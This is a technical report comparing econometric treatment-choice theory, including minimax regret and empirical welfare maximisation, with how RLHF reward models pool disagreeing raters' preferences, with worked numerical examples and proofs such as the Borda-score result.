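# Treatment choice econometrics and the aggregation of disagreeing raters in reward learning

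## The two problems and how they correspond

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A developer fits a scoring function to many such picks, then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Treatment choice is a branch of econometrics that studies how a planner should use the results of a trial or survey to decide who gets which treatment, such as a drug or a training course. In both problems, one party uses data from a few people to decide for many, who may respond differently to the decision. A drug may help some patients and harm others, and a blunt answer may please some readers and offend others.

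Economists who work on treatment choice state what they want to maximise, then ask how far a decision based on a limited sample may fall short of the best one. RLHF developed without this practice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats conflicting judgements as noisy readings of a single truth. The fitting procedure then settles the trade-off between people who disagree, without anyone having to state it. How much the economists' method could help here depends first on how closely the two problems match.

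### From comparisons to a reward model

The people who compare responses are called raters (also annotators, labellers or evaluators). Developers ask them for comparisons because, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. An early interface at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while other products offer only a thumb up or down. Lambert adds that in practice almost everyone trains on pairs and reduces each pair to a chosen and a rejected response.

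The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such picks into scores. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*) and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*y* beats *y*′) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The function σ is the logistic function. A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. To study raters one at a time, it helps to separate how much a person values a response from how reliably that person picks the response they value more. If *u*ᵢ(*y*) is the utility, or value, of response *y* to rater *i*, then

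P(rater *i* picks *y* over *y*′) = σ(η · (*u*ᵢ(*y*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*′)))

The parameter η is the choice sharpness, which most papers call the inverse temperature and many write as β. If a rater values one response 0.2 more than another, they pick it 55% of the time when η = 1, 73% when η = 5, and 98% when η = 20. Only the product of η and the utility gap enters the formula, so a small gap with sharp choices can give the same probabilities as a large gap with noisier ones. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores estimated from such data therefore have no natural zero or unit.

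To fit the scores, the developer looks for the scoring function that makes the recorded picks most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the picks gives the likelihood; taking its logarithm and reversing the sign gives the logistic loss, which training makes as small as possible:

Loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))))

The sum runs over all comparisons, with *y*⁺ the winner and *y*⁻ the loser of each. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner scores two points higher, and 2.13 if the winner scores two points lower. The scoring function, called the reward model, is a neural network, which developers often build from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. It can therefore score prompts and responses that no rater has seen, which is why developers train it.

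The loss has no term for who made a comparison. A reward model fitted in this way is a pooled reward model: it handles all the picks as if one person had made them. Suppose that 100 raters compare the same two responses and 70 choose *y*. The loss for that pair is lowest when the gap in scores is log(70/30), about 0.85. The answer is the same if all 100 raters waver and each would pick *y* seven times in ten, and if 70 of them are certain of *y* and 30 are certain of *y*′. (Over many responses, the pooled scores put the responses in the order of an old voting rule, the Borda count, as a later section explains.)

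### From the reward model to a policy

The policy of a language model is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a prompt. In the last stage of RLHF the developer adjusts the policy to earn high rewards, but charges it for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage:

maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the new policy and π_ref the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the responses the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number λ sets the price of moving, and the whole device is known as the KL constraint. (Halpern and colleagues write 1/β for λ, so their β is not the choice sharpness.) If training reached the exact optimum, the new policy would be

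π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / λ)

which means that each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that rises steeply with its reward.

The size of λ strongly affects how often the policy writes the response that a minority of raters prefers. Take the two responses above, with a gap of 0.85, and suppose that the reference model writes each equally often. With λ = 1, the new policy writes *y* 70% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who preferred it. With λ = 0.1, it writes *y* more than 99.9% of the time and almost never writes the response that 30 raters in 100 preferred. Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the formula for the optimal policy into the logistic loss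 and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, but it still pools the raters.

These steps made up most of the recipe in 2022 but no longer do. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. OpenAI's InstructGPT (March 2022) followed the steps in order, DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) relied mainly on training on tasks with checkable answers, and many recipes of 2026 train separate specialist models and merge them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics, which are sets of written criteria that a language model marks against, as a further source of reward. Developers still use human comparisons. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure under European Union law, includes "human-preference data" in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family, and according to Anthropic's *System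 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, hired workers help to improve the company's models through "preference selection". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from vendors, professionals and users but no comparisons, though the form has no field for them, so the omission is little evidence that OpenAI doesn't use them. It is hard to tell from outside how much developers rely on the comparisons. Lambert calls the collection of such data the most opaque part of the process, and writes in a textbook published by Manning that AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation. That would not remove the disagreement, because someone still has to choose the principles by which an AI judges, and as Halpern and colleagues note, a written constitution for a model is itself the product of aggregating people's views.

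### Treatment choice

Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews the econometric literature and dates its beginning to a 2004 paper by Charles Manski. The literature's basic concept is the potential outcome. Suppose the treatment is a training course and the outcome is months in work over the following two years. Each person *i* has two potential outcomes: *Y*ᵢ(1), the months in work after taking the course, and *Y*ᵢ(0), the months in work without it. The researcher observes only one of these for each person, because nobody can both take the course and go without it. But if the researcher assigns the course at random, those who take it are, on average, similar to those who don't. The difference between the two groups' mean outcomes then estimates the average gain from the course, even though the researcher never observes any individual's gain.

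A treatment rule *d* assigns a treatment to each person on the basis of covariates *X*, the characteristics that the planner can observe, such as age. A welfare function turns everyone's outcomes into one number to be maximised. The usual choice is the average outcome when everybody gets what the rule assigns:

*W*(*d*) = E[*Y*(*d*(*X*))]

Regret is the welfare of the best available rule, *d**, minus the welfare of the rule that the planner chose from the data, *d̂*. Because the choice depends on which people happened to be in the sample, economists take the average over all the samples that the trial could have produced:

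Regret = E[*W*(*d**) − *W*(*d̂*)]

Suppose the course adds four months of work for younger people and takes away two for older people, and each group is half the population. Training only the young gains two months per head, training everyone gains one, and training nobody gains nothing, so the regrets of the three rules are zero, one and two months respectively. If a trial of a certain size leads the planner to train only the young nine times in ten and everyone the tenth time, the expected regret is 0.1 months per head.

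Opocher points out that low regret in this sense is a property of the whole procedure, from the design of the trial to the final decision, and gives no assurance about the recommendation that one particular sample produces. The planner also cannot compute regret in advance, because it depends on the truth about the population, which the trial is meant to find out. Most of the theory is therefore about finding a procedure whose regret stays small whatever the truth is, and economists have derived bounds on that worst case. Opocher describes the worst-case regret as the largest bill the planner could expect if they had to compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment.

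### Side by side

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) includes a table of the differences between elections and RLHF. The table below does the same for treatment choice.

| Treatment choice | Reward learning | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Response, or a whole policy | A trial tests a few treatments; the possible responses are endless |
| Treatment rule | Policy of the language model | Close, though a policy gives probabilities |
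| Covariates | Prompt, and the user's traits if the model has them | Close for prompts; a pooled reward model ignores traits |
| Potential outcome | Utility of a response to a person | Loose: raters do not report utilities |
| Trial subjects | Raters | Loose: raters may not resemble users |
| Assignment of treatments | Choice of which responses each rater compares | Close if the developer randomises |
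| Planner | Developer | Close |
| Welfare function | Usually unstated | The developer would have to supply one |
| Regret | Utility lost by comparison with the best policy | Undefined until there is a welfare function |

Treatment rules that assign treatments at random are unusual in economics. Theorists have proved such rules optimal in several settings, but Opocher finds it hard to imagine a policymaker using one on a whole population. Language models routinely sample their responses at random, so these results may be more useful to developers than to governments.

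The row on covariates matters more to people who disagree. In the training course example, the planner can serve both age groups by training the young and leaving the old alone. But a model whose only input is the prompt gives the same mixture of responses to everyone who types it. If two groups want different answers to the same question, the model can't give each group its own, so at least one group does worse than it could have. A planner who must treat everyone alike faces the same problem, but that is one case among many in treatment choice, while it is the normal case in pooled reward learning.

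Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, matches the logging probability of reinforcement learning (the chance that the system which produced the data took a given action) with the propensity of causal inference (the chance that a person got a given treatment), but cautions that the labels describe roles and do not supply the assumptions that connect them. A developer who borrows the economists' formulas has to check that their assumptions hold for raters, and two of those assumptions are in serious doubt.

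### Wins instead of outcomes

A trial records outcomes in units, such as months in work or years of life, while a comparison records only which response the rater chose. The comparison is more informative in one respect, because the rater has seen both alternatives and a trial subject has experienced only one. But it doesn't show how much better the chosen response was, which is needed to compute an average.

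Suppose that raters always pick the response they value more, and that *y* beats *y*′ in 70% of comparisons. If the 70% value *y* only 0.1 more, while the other 30% value *y*′ 0.9 more, then *y* is worse on average by 0.20. If the sizes are swapped, *y* is better on average by 0.60. Both cases produce the same comparison data, so adding more raters would not distinguish them. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem persists when raters sometimes make mistakes, unless the probability of picking a response is a linear function of the gap in utility, and the logistic function is not linear. Richer feedback can recover some of the missing information, and a later section discusses what to collect. According to Lambert, developers who do gather ratings on a scale mostly keep them as supplementary data and train on the pairs.

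### Raters instead of users

The other doubt is whether the sample represents the target population. Opocher notes that the mainstream theory of treatment choice assumes that study participants come from the same population as the people who will be treated. Economists know that this assumption often fails, and some recent work relaxes it. RLHF papers tend to make the same assumption implicitly, through their notation. Halpern and colleagues, for instance, define a rater as a random draw from the target population, which is mathematically convenient. Dai and Fleisig, however, remark that evaluators are not always representative of the general population and that nothing guarantees which evaluators will judge which responses.

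Raters also differ from trial subjects in that they are paid to work from instructions, which may matter as much. InstructGPT's raters had pages of instructions on how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert lists among the open questions whether annotators follow such instructions or their own values, and whether labels made at work carry over to end users. If raters follow the instructions, their choices are evidence of what the developer asked for, and two raters may disagree because they read the instructions differently. OpenAI has avoided this problem by asking users directly, showing them two answers side by side in ChatGPT, though the users who bother to choose may not be typical either.

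### A running example

The following example was invented for this report. A model can give four responses to one prompt. The prompt might ask for comments on a draft, with S the bluntest response and V the gentlest. Group A is 60% of people and group B is 40%, and everyone within a group has the same utilities.

| Response | Utility to group A (60%) | Utility to group B (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1.00 | 0.00 |
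| T | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| U | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| V | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The example assumes that a utility of 0.50 means the same in either group, which no set of comparisons could establish. Group A ranks the responses S, T, U, V from best to worst, and group B ranks them in reverse, so any change of response raises one group's utility and lowers the other's. The gains and losses differ in size. Moving from S to T lowers group A's utility by 0.05 and raises group B's by 0.20, while moving from U to V lowers group A's by 0.35 and raises group B's by 0.15. A developer with a pooled reward model would see only the pooled wins and losses, not these utilities. Later sections apply different rules to this table.

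## How treatment choice learns a rule and bounds its regret

Treatment choice takes its framework from the statistician Abraham Wald, who began in 1939 to study how people should act on the results of a sample. In Wald's framework, a planner chooses a function before seeing any data, and the function gives a decision for every possible sample. An example is "Train everyone if the trained group did better, otherwise train no one." Wald judged each function by its average welfare over all possible samples. That average depends on the truth about the population, so the planner calculates it separately for each truth they consider possible, called a state.

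Economists were slow to take up Wald's scheme. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, recounts that they concentrated on estimating quantities and testing hypotheses, and left planners to act on the estimates as if they were exact. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, applied the scheme to data from a randomised experiment and judged treatment rules by their regret.

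### Choosing among rules

One rule rarely does best in every state, so the planner needs a way to weigh better results in one state against worse results in another. Suppose people who don't take the training course work for 10 of the next 24 months. The planner considers two states possible. The course raises this to 14 months in one state and lowers it to 8 in the other. A pilot study gives the correct result 80% of the time in either state. Without randomizing, the planner has four possible rules.

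| Rule | Average months if the course helps | Average months if it harms | Lower of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train nobody | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Train everybody | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Follow the pilot | 13.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Do the opposite of the pilot | 10.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Following the pilot beats doing the opposite in both states, so the planner can discard the last rule. Any of the other three could be the right choice, depending on the criterion.

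A Bayesian planner gives each state a probability and picks the rule with the highest average welfare. If the planner thinks the chance that the course helps is below 1/9, they train nobody, whatever the pilot finds. If they think it is above 2/3, they train everybody, and in between they follow the pilot. This works well when the planner has good grounds for the probability, but two planners with different probabilities can draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

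Maximin needs no probabilities. It ranks rules by their welfare in the worst state, so here it selects the rule of training nobody. It would do so even if the pilot were right 99% of the time, because following the pilot would yield 9.98 months in the bad state, compared with 10 from training nobody. Manski's lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, quote the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 objection that the criterion is "ultra-pessimistic" and can lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

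Savage's alternative, minimax regret, ranks rules by their largest regret across the states, and in the example it favours following the pilot. (The planner could do slightly better by randomizing, following the pilot with probability 5/6 and training everybody otherwise, for a largest regret of 0.67.) Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, explains that maximin guards against states in which outcomes are bad, even if the planner can't improve them, whereas minimax regret guards against states in which the decision matters a great deal. The states here are rival accounts of the whole population, only one of which is true. A later section covers minimax regret over groups, all of which exist at once.

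Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on a third that the planner rejects. Suppose there is no pilot. Training everybody has a largest regret of 2 and training nobody has one of 4, so the planner trains everybody. Now add an option that yields 0 months in work if the course helps and 15 if it harms. The best outcome if the course harms is now 15 months, which raises the largest regret of training everybody to 7 and that of training nobody to 5. The new option has a largest regret of 14, so the planner rejects it and trains nobody. This could be a nuisance in reward learning, where the list of candidate responses is open-ended and somebody has to decide which ones count as available.

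### Two treatments

With two treatments the calculation is short. Let τ be the average gain from adopting a new treatment, which is negative if the treatment does harm. A wrong choice costs |τ|, so in any state

Regret = (probability of choosing the worse treatment) × |τ|

Expected regret is largest when the treatments differ by a moderate amount. If they are nearly equal, errors may be common but do little harm. If the difference is large enough that the data almost always make it clear, errors are rare.

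To find them, suppose that a trial gives an estimate of τ that follows a normal distribution around the truth with standard error *s*, and that the planner adopts the treatment if the estimate is positive. If τ is positive, the planner errs when the estimate comes out below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−τ/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Writing *h* for τ/*s*, the gain in units of the standard error,

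Regret = *s* · *h* · Φ(−*h*)

The derivative of *h*Φ(−*h*) is zero where Φ(−*h*) = *h*φ(*h*), with φ the normal density. The solution is *h* ≈ 0.75, where the planner errs 22.6% of the time and *h*Φ(−*h*) is 0.170. The calculation for harmful treatments is symmetric, so the maximum regret is about 0.17*s*.

Suppose a trial assigns 200 subjects to each of two treatments, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, such as whether a person finds work when about half do. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, and the maximum regret is 0.0085. Whatever the treatments' true effects, a planner who relies on this trial loses on average fewer than nine jobs per thousand people compared with one who knows which treatment is better. Halving the maximum regret takes four times as many subjects.

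Manski's 2004 paper used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size and any outcomes within a known range, instead of the normal approximation. In the form that Opocher gives, the bound for this trial is 0.030, three and a half times the figure from the normal approximation. It is larger because it is guaranteed to hold without any approximation.

### The significance test

Medical researchers usually follow a different rule, adopting a new treatment only if a test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that it is no better than the old one. With a one-sided test, the estimate must exceed 1.645*s*, or 0.082 in the trial above.

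| True gain from the treatment | Error rate, adopting if the estimate is positive | Regret | Error rate, 5% test | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 21% | 0.0085 | 0.7% | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 42% | 0.0042 | 93% | 0.0093 |
| 0.04 | 21% | 0.0085 | 80% | 0.0320 |
| 0.07 | 8% | 0.0057 | 60% | 0.0418 |
| 0.10 | 2% | 0.0023 | 36% | 0.0361 |

The test almost eliminates the loss from adopting bad treatments, but the planner misses many good ones. The test's maximum regret is about 0.84*s*, or 0.042, nearly five times that of the simple rule. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, complains that the theory of testing gives no reason to tolerate a 10–20% chance of missing a good treatment but only a 5% chance of adopting a bad one, and that it leaves out the size of the losses.

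A defender of the test could answer that harm from a new drug is worse than a missed benefit. Opocher describes a version of minimax regret, due to Aleksey Tetenov, that accommodates this view by multiplying the regret from wrongful adoption by a factor *K*. The 5% cutoff is the best choice when *K* is roughly 100. Some regulators might accept that figure, but the usual test lets them apply it without having to state it. A developer who replaces one reward model with another only after a significant result in the new model's favour also applies such a factor without having to state it.

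### Exact and large-sample results

The rule "adopt if the estimate is positive" is an instance of the empirical success rule, which means choosing the treatment with the better average in the sample. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, worked out the exact minimax-regret rule and found that empirical success often comes close to it, but not for small samples and some trial designs. If each outcome is a success or a failure and nothing else is known, the planner computes

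*N*₁(*ȳ*₁ − ½) − *N*₀(*ȳ*₀ − ½)

where *N*₁ and *N*₀ are the numbers of subjects on the new and old treatments and *ȳ*₁ and *ȳ*₀ their success rates. They adopt the new treatment if the result is positive, keep the old one if it is negative, and toss a coin if it is zero. With equal numbers on each treatment this is the same as comparing success rates. But suppose that coin tosses put three subjects on the new treatment, all of whom succeeded, and ten on the old one, of whom nine succeeded. Empirical success favours the new treatment, by 100% to 90%. Stoye's formula gives 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, so the planner keeps the old one: nine successes in ten are stronger evidence that a treatment is good than three in three.

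Stoye proved this using a game in which the planner picks a rule and an opponent picks the state that makes regret largest. The planner's best strategy is the minimax-regret rule. If outcomes can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the planner can first replace each outcome with the toss of a coin whose probability of heads equals that outcome, and then apply the same rule. *A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* extends the result to any finite number of treatments when each has the same number of subjects.

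Exact results of this kind exist only for simple settings. Hirano and Porter (2009), in *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules*, used large-sample approximations to cover many more. Because any reasonable rule finds the better treatment with enough data, they considered gains that shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* as the sample grows, which keeps the choice hard. In the limit, the problem becomes guessing from a single draw from a normal distribution whether its mean is positive. Their 2006 draft shows that no rule has a smaller maximum regret in this limit than adopting the treatment when an efficient estimate, one with the smallest possible standard error, is positive. That rule's maximum regret is again 0.17 standard errors. Using a noisier estimator or a cutoff above zero makes it larger. The guarantee covers only cases where the treatments are almost equally good, but the choice is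 easy when they are far apart.

An estimate that is efficient within a model can still lead to poor choices if the model is wrong. Manski's 2019 paper calls fitting a model and then choosing whatever would be best if it were true "as-if optimisation". He argues that a planner should judge this practice by its welfare in all the states they consider possible, including those in which the model is wrong. Standard RLHF is as-if optimisation because the developer trains the policy as if the pooled reward model's scores were right. By Manski's standard, the developer should ask how the policy performs in states where raters disagree, since almost everyone accepts that they do.

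### Empirical welfare maximisation

So far the planner has had to treat everyone alike. If people differ in age, education or income, the planner may want a rule that depends on these traits, and there are far more such rules than subjects in any trial. One way to choose a rule is to fit a model of who benefits. In *Who Should Be Treated?*, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) proposed a more direct method, empirical welfare maximisation (EWM). The planner fixes a class of acceptable rules, estimates the welfare of each from the trial, and chooses the one with the highest estimate.

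A rule in this method is a set *G* of people who get the treatment. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, gives the estimate of its welfare as

*W*ₙ(*G*) = (1/*n*) Σ [ *Y*ᵢ*D*ᵢ / *e*(*X*ᵢ) · 1{*X*ᵢ ∈ *G*} + *Y*ᵢ(1 − *D*ᵢ) / (1 − *e*(*X*ᵢ)) · 1{*X*ᵢ ∉ *G*} ]

*Y*ᵢ is the outcome of subject *i*, *D*ᵢ is 1 if the subject got the treatment in the trial and 0 otherwise, and *e*(*X*ᵢ) is the probability that the experimenter assigned the treatment to someone with traits *X*ᵢ. Each term in curly brackets equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so only subjects whose actual treatment agrees with the rule contribute. Dividing by the probability of the treatment status they were assigned makes up for the subjects left out. For example, if a third of the subjects went without the treatment, each untreated subject who contributes counts as three.

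Suppose that a coin flip decided who took the training course from the previous section, and that the trial had only four subjects. A young person who took the course worked 14 months and one who didn't worked 10. An older person who took it worked 8 months and one who didn't worked 10. The estimate for each rule uses only the subjects whose treatment matches the rule, and it doubles their months because each had a one-in-two chance of getting that treatment. The estimated welfare is therefore (28 + 20)/4 = 12 months for training only the young, (28 + 16)/4 = 11 for training everyone and (20 + 20)/4 = 10 for training nobody.

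The class of rules has to be limited. If the planner could single out any set of people, the rule with the highest estimate would be one that fits chance features of the sample. (With a continuous trait and no restrictions, the exact minimax-regret rule ignores the data, as a later section explains.) Limits also suit public policy, since officials have to explain the rules and people dislike odd ones. Kitagawa and Tetenov measure the size of a class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, *v*, which is the largest number of people whom the rules in the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. Rules of the form "treat everyone younger than *t*" can do this for one person but not for two, because they can't treat the older of the two alone, so *v* = 1. Rules that score people by a weighted sum of two traits and treat those above a cutoff have *v* = 3.

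The main theorem bounds the expected regret of EWM, in comparison with the best rule in the class, whatever the truth about the population:

Maximum regret ≤ *C* · (*M*/κ) · √(*v*/*n*)

Here *M* is the length of the range in which outcomes must lie, *n* is the number of subjects, and *C* is a constant that is the same in all applications. Everyone in the trial had at least a chance κ of getting each treatment. The bound holds because the chosen rule looks at least as good in the sample as the best rule in the class, so if it is in fact worse, the estimates for one or both must be off. The regret can't exceed the sum of the two errors, which is at most twice the largest estimation error for any rule in the class. The VC dimension controls how large that error can get.

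Kitagawa and Tetenov also proved a lower bound. Once *n* is at least 16*v*, no method can guarantee a maximum regret below about 0.03 · *M* · √(*v*/*n*). The two bounds shrink at the same rate, so no other method can improve on EWM by more than a constant factor in the worst case. That factor could be large, because they don't give a value for *C*. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that quadrupling the sample halves the bound than for stating a regret in months or dollars. Regret falls faster if the class includes the best possible rule and few people have a gain near zero. For example, if the share of people whose gain is smaller than *t* is proportional to *t*, regret falls with *n*^(−2/3) instead of *n*^(−1/2).

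Tetenov's slides apply EWM to an American trial of job training with 11,204 adult applicants. The experimenters assigned two-thirds of them to the programme. The outcome is earnings over 30 months minus an average cost of $774 per assignment. The rules can use years of education and earlier earnings. Training everyone would gain $383 per applicant.

| Method | Share of applicants treated | Estimated gain per applicant |
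|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, then treat those with a predicted gain | 96% | $466 |
| EWM with a linear score | 90% | $712 |
| EWM with one cutoff for each trait | 83% | $687 |
| Flexible regression, then treat those with a predicted gain | 69% | $1,257 |

The flexible regression appears to perform best by a wide margin, but its rule is also the most likely to fit noise. Even the $712 estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −$107 to $1,532, so a trial of this size can leave much doubt about whether a targeted programme pays for itself.

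Suppose each prompt has two possible responses, *D* records which one a user saw, and *Y* is the user's rating. If a developer chose the response at random and recorded the probabilities, the formula applies unchanged. But a language model can give a vast number of responses, each with a tiny probability, so κ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless. The policy is also a neural network, whose VC dimension grows with its number of weights, which may be in the billions, and a larger VC dimension loosens the bound. The method fits better at the end of development, when a developer has a few finished models and must pick one. A class of 16 rules has a VC dimension of at most four, because dividing five people in every possible way takes 32 rules.

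Tetenov points out that adding a constant to every outcome can change which rule EWM selects in a finite sample, even though it changes nothing of substance. This happens because the weights in the formula don't sum exactly to *n*. Subtracting the sample mean from every outcome beforehand solves the problem. This should be done with reward scores, since they have no natural zero.

### When the assignment probabilities are unknown

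Much of the data that a planner might want to use comes from ordinary administration, not from a trial, and the planner has to estimate *e*(*X*). Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound then gets worse, because it also depends on how fast the estimates of *e*(*X*) improve, which can be slow. Athey and Wager (2021), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, got around this with a doubly robust score, which combines estimated probabilities *ê* with predictions *m̂*₁ and *m̂*₀ of each person's outcome with and without the treatment:

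Γᵢ = *m̂*₁(*X*ᵢ) − *m̂*₀(*X*ᵢ) + *D*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ − *m̂*₁(*X*ᵢ)) / *ê*(*X*ᵢ) − (1 − *D*ᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *m̂*₀(*X*ᵢ)) / (1 − *ê*(*X*ᵢ))

Each person's score is the predicted gain, corrected by the prediction error for the treatment they got. The planner then chooses the set *G* with the highest total score.

On average the score is right if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, which leaves only a small error in the score. Suppose that people would work 14 months on average after the course and the prediction is 13, and that half of them took the course but the estimate is 55%. The prediction alone is off by one month. Weighting by the wrong probability gives 14 × 0.50/0.55 = 12.7, which is off by 1.3. The doubly robust estimate is 13 + 1 × 0.50/0.55 = 13.9, which is off by 0.1. Because the errors multiply, the regret can still fall with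 1/√*n* in large samples even when both sets of estimates converge rather slowly. The method assumes that people with the same recorded traits got the treatment, or not, for reasons unrelated to how it would affect them, which may well be false for ratings that users volunteer.

### Objections to the guarantee

Critics say that worst cases can be far-fetched. Opocher concedes that the states which attain the bounds are often degenerate distributions that nobody would expect, and accepts this in exchange for assuming so little. In the two-treatment problem, the worst case is a gain of 0.75 standard errors, which is not far-fetched but oddly depends on the sample size. The worst case is a gain of 0.038 for a planner with 400 subjects and 0.0038 for one with 40,000. A Bayesian would object that the size of the trial is no evidence about the treatment. The planner can reply by ruling out states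 that are not credible or, as Opocher suggests, by looking for the worst case only among states that remain plausible given the data. The second reply makes minimax reasoning less distinct from Bayesian reasoning, which may not matter much.

A more practical objection, raised in the previous section, is that the guarantee covers only the procedure. In the 400-subject trial, the maximum regret is 0.0085 before the results are known. If the estimate is then barely above zero, at 0.0035, a planner who initially thought all gains equally likely would expect to lose 0.018 by adopting the treatment, more than twice the maximum regret calculated beforehand. If the estimate were 0.15, the expected loss would be about 0.00002. Under the rule, the planner adopts the treatment in both cases, with the same guarantee.

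Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, make the point with a trial in which successes count +1, failures −1 and the old treatment 0. If the trial yields 100 successes and 99 failures, empirical success means treating everyone. If one success had been a failure, it would mean treating no one. They propose to minimise the average of the *squared* regret, which equals the square of the expected regret plus its variance, so that a rule is worse if it sometimes goes badly wrong. The best rule is then to treat a fraction of the population:

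Fraction treated = exp(2.46*t*) / (1 + exp(2.46*t*))

where *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error. With 100 successes and 99 failures the planner treats 54% of people, and if one outcome flips, 46%. At *t* = 2 they treat more than 99%.

This insurance raises expected regret. When the true gain is one standard error, Kitagawa and colleagues find that expected regret is 0.209 under the fractional rule and 0.159 under empirical success. But the planner has a 16% chance of choosing wrongly for everybody under empirical success, and a 1.4% chance of losing more than 95% of the possible gain under the fractional rule. Which rule is better depends on whether the planner should be averse to variance in regret. An official who makes one decision for a whole country may have good reason to be averse to it. A developer who makes thousands of small decisions, one for each kind of prompt,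 has less reason, since many of the errors will average out.

The formula has the same shape as the policy that RLHF produces. For two responses that the reference model is equally likely to produce, the optimal policy under the KL constraint gives the first with probability σ(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in reward. The two formulas agree if λ is about 0.41 times the standard error of the gap. This suggests that the developer should hedge more where the reward model is uncertain and lower λ as comparisons accumulate, rather than use a single fixed value. But the match is only formal, because it requires rewards in units of welfare, and developers also use the KL constraint for other purposes, such as keeping the text fluent.

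All these results assume that a large enough sample would reveal which treatment is better, but this is often false, for instance when the trial's subjects differ from the people the planner will treat. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, derived the exact minimax-regret rule for a broad class of such problems with normal errors. The planner chooses one treatment without randomising, based on a weighted average of the observations, if the ambiguity that would remain with unlimited data is small relative to the noise, and randomises if it is large. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, found that with squared regret the planner always randomises, and that the fraction assigned to each treatment moves towards one half as the ambiguity grows.

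More data may not help in such cases. Stoye (2007) considers a trial that can't reach part of the population, where the planner knows nothing about how the missing people would respond. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the maximum regret can't fall below half the missing share. If 10% are missing, that lower bound is 0.05, and by Stoye's formula a sample of about 130 already reaches it. Adding subjects from the other 90% doesn't reduce the maximum regret any further. A developer whose raters leave out a tenth of the users is in the same position, unless the developer knows something about how those users differ.

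## Which averaging a pooled reward model performs

A developer who trains a pooled reward model states no welfare function, but minimising the loss still combines people's judgements by a definite rule. According to Rawat, that rule depends on how the developer samples the responses, how raters turn their values into choices, and which loss the developer uses. For the logistic loss, a few lines of calculus give the rule.

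### The fit ranks responses by Borda score

Take a single prompt. For each comparison the developer draws two responses independently from a distribution *D*, and a random rater picks one. The Borda score of a response *y* is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative *z*:

Borda(*y*) = Σ *D*(*z*) · P(*y* beats *z*)

The sum runs over all responses *z*, and a response paired with itself counts as half a win. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and can set each response's score independently of the others, the fitted scores *r* rank the responses by their Borda scores.

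To prove this, start at the minimum of the loss, where the derivative with respect to each score is zero. The derivative for *r*(*y*) is proportional to the win rate that the fitted model predicts for *y*, minus the win rate that *y* actually has. The two must therefore be equal:

Σ *D*(*z*) · σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = Borda(*y*)

Replacing *r*(*y*) on the left with a variable *t* gives a function *g*(*t*) that is the same for every response and increases with *t*, because σ is increasing. Since Borda(*y*) = *g*(*r*(*y*)), a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher *r*.

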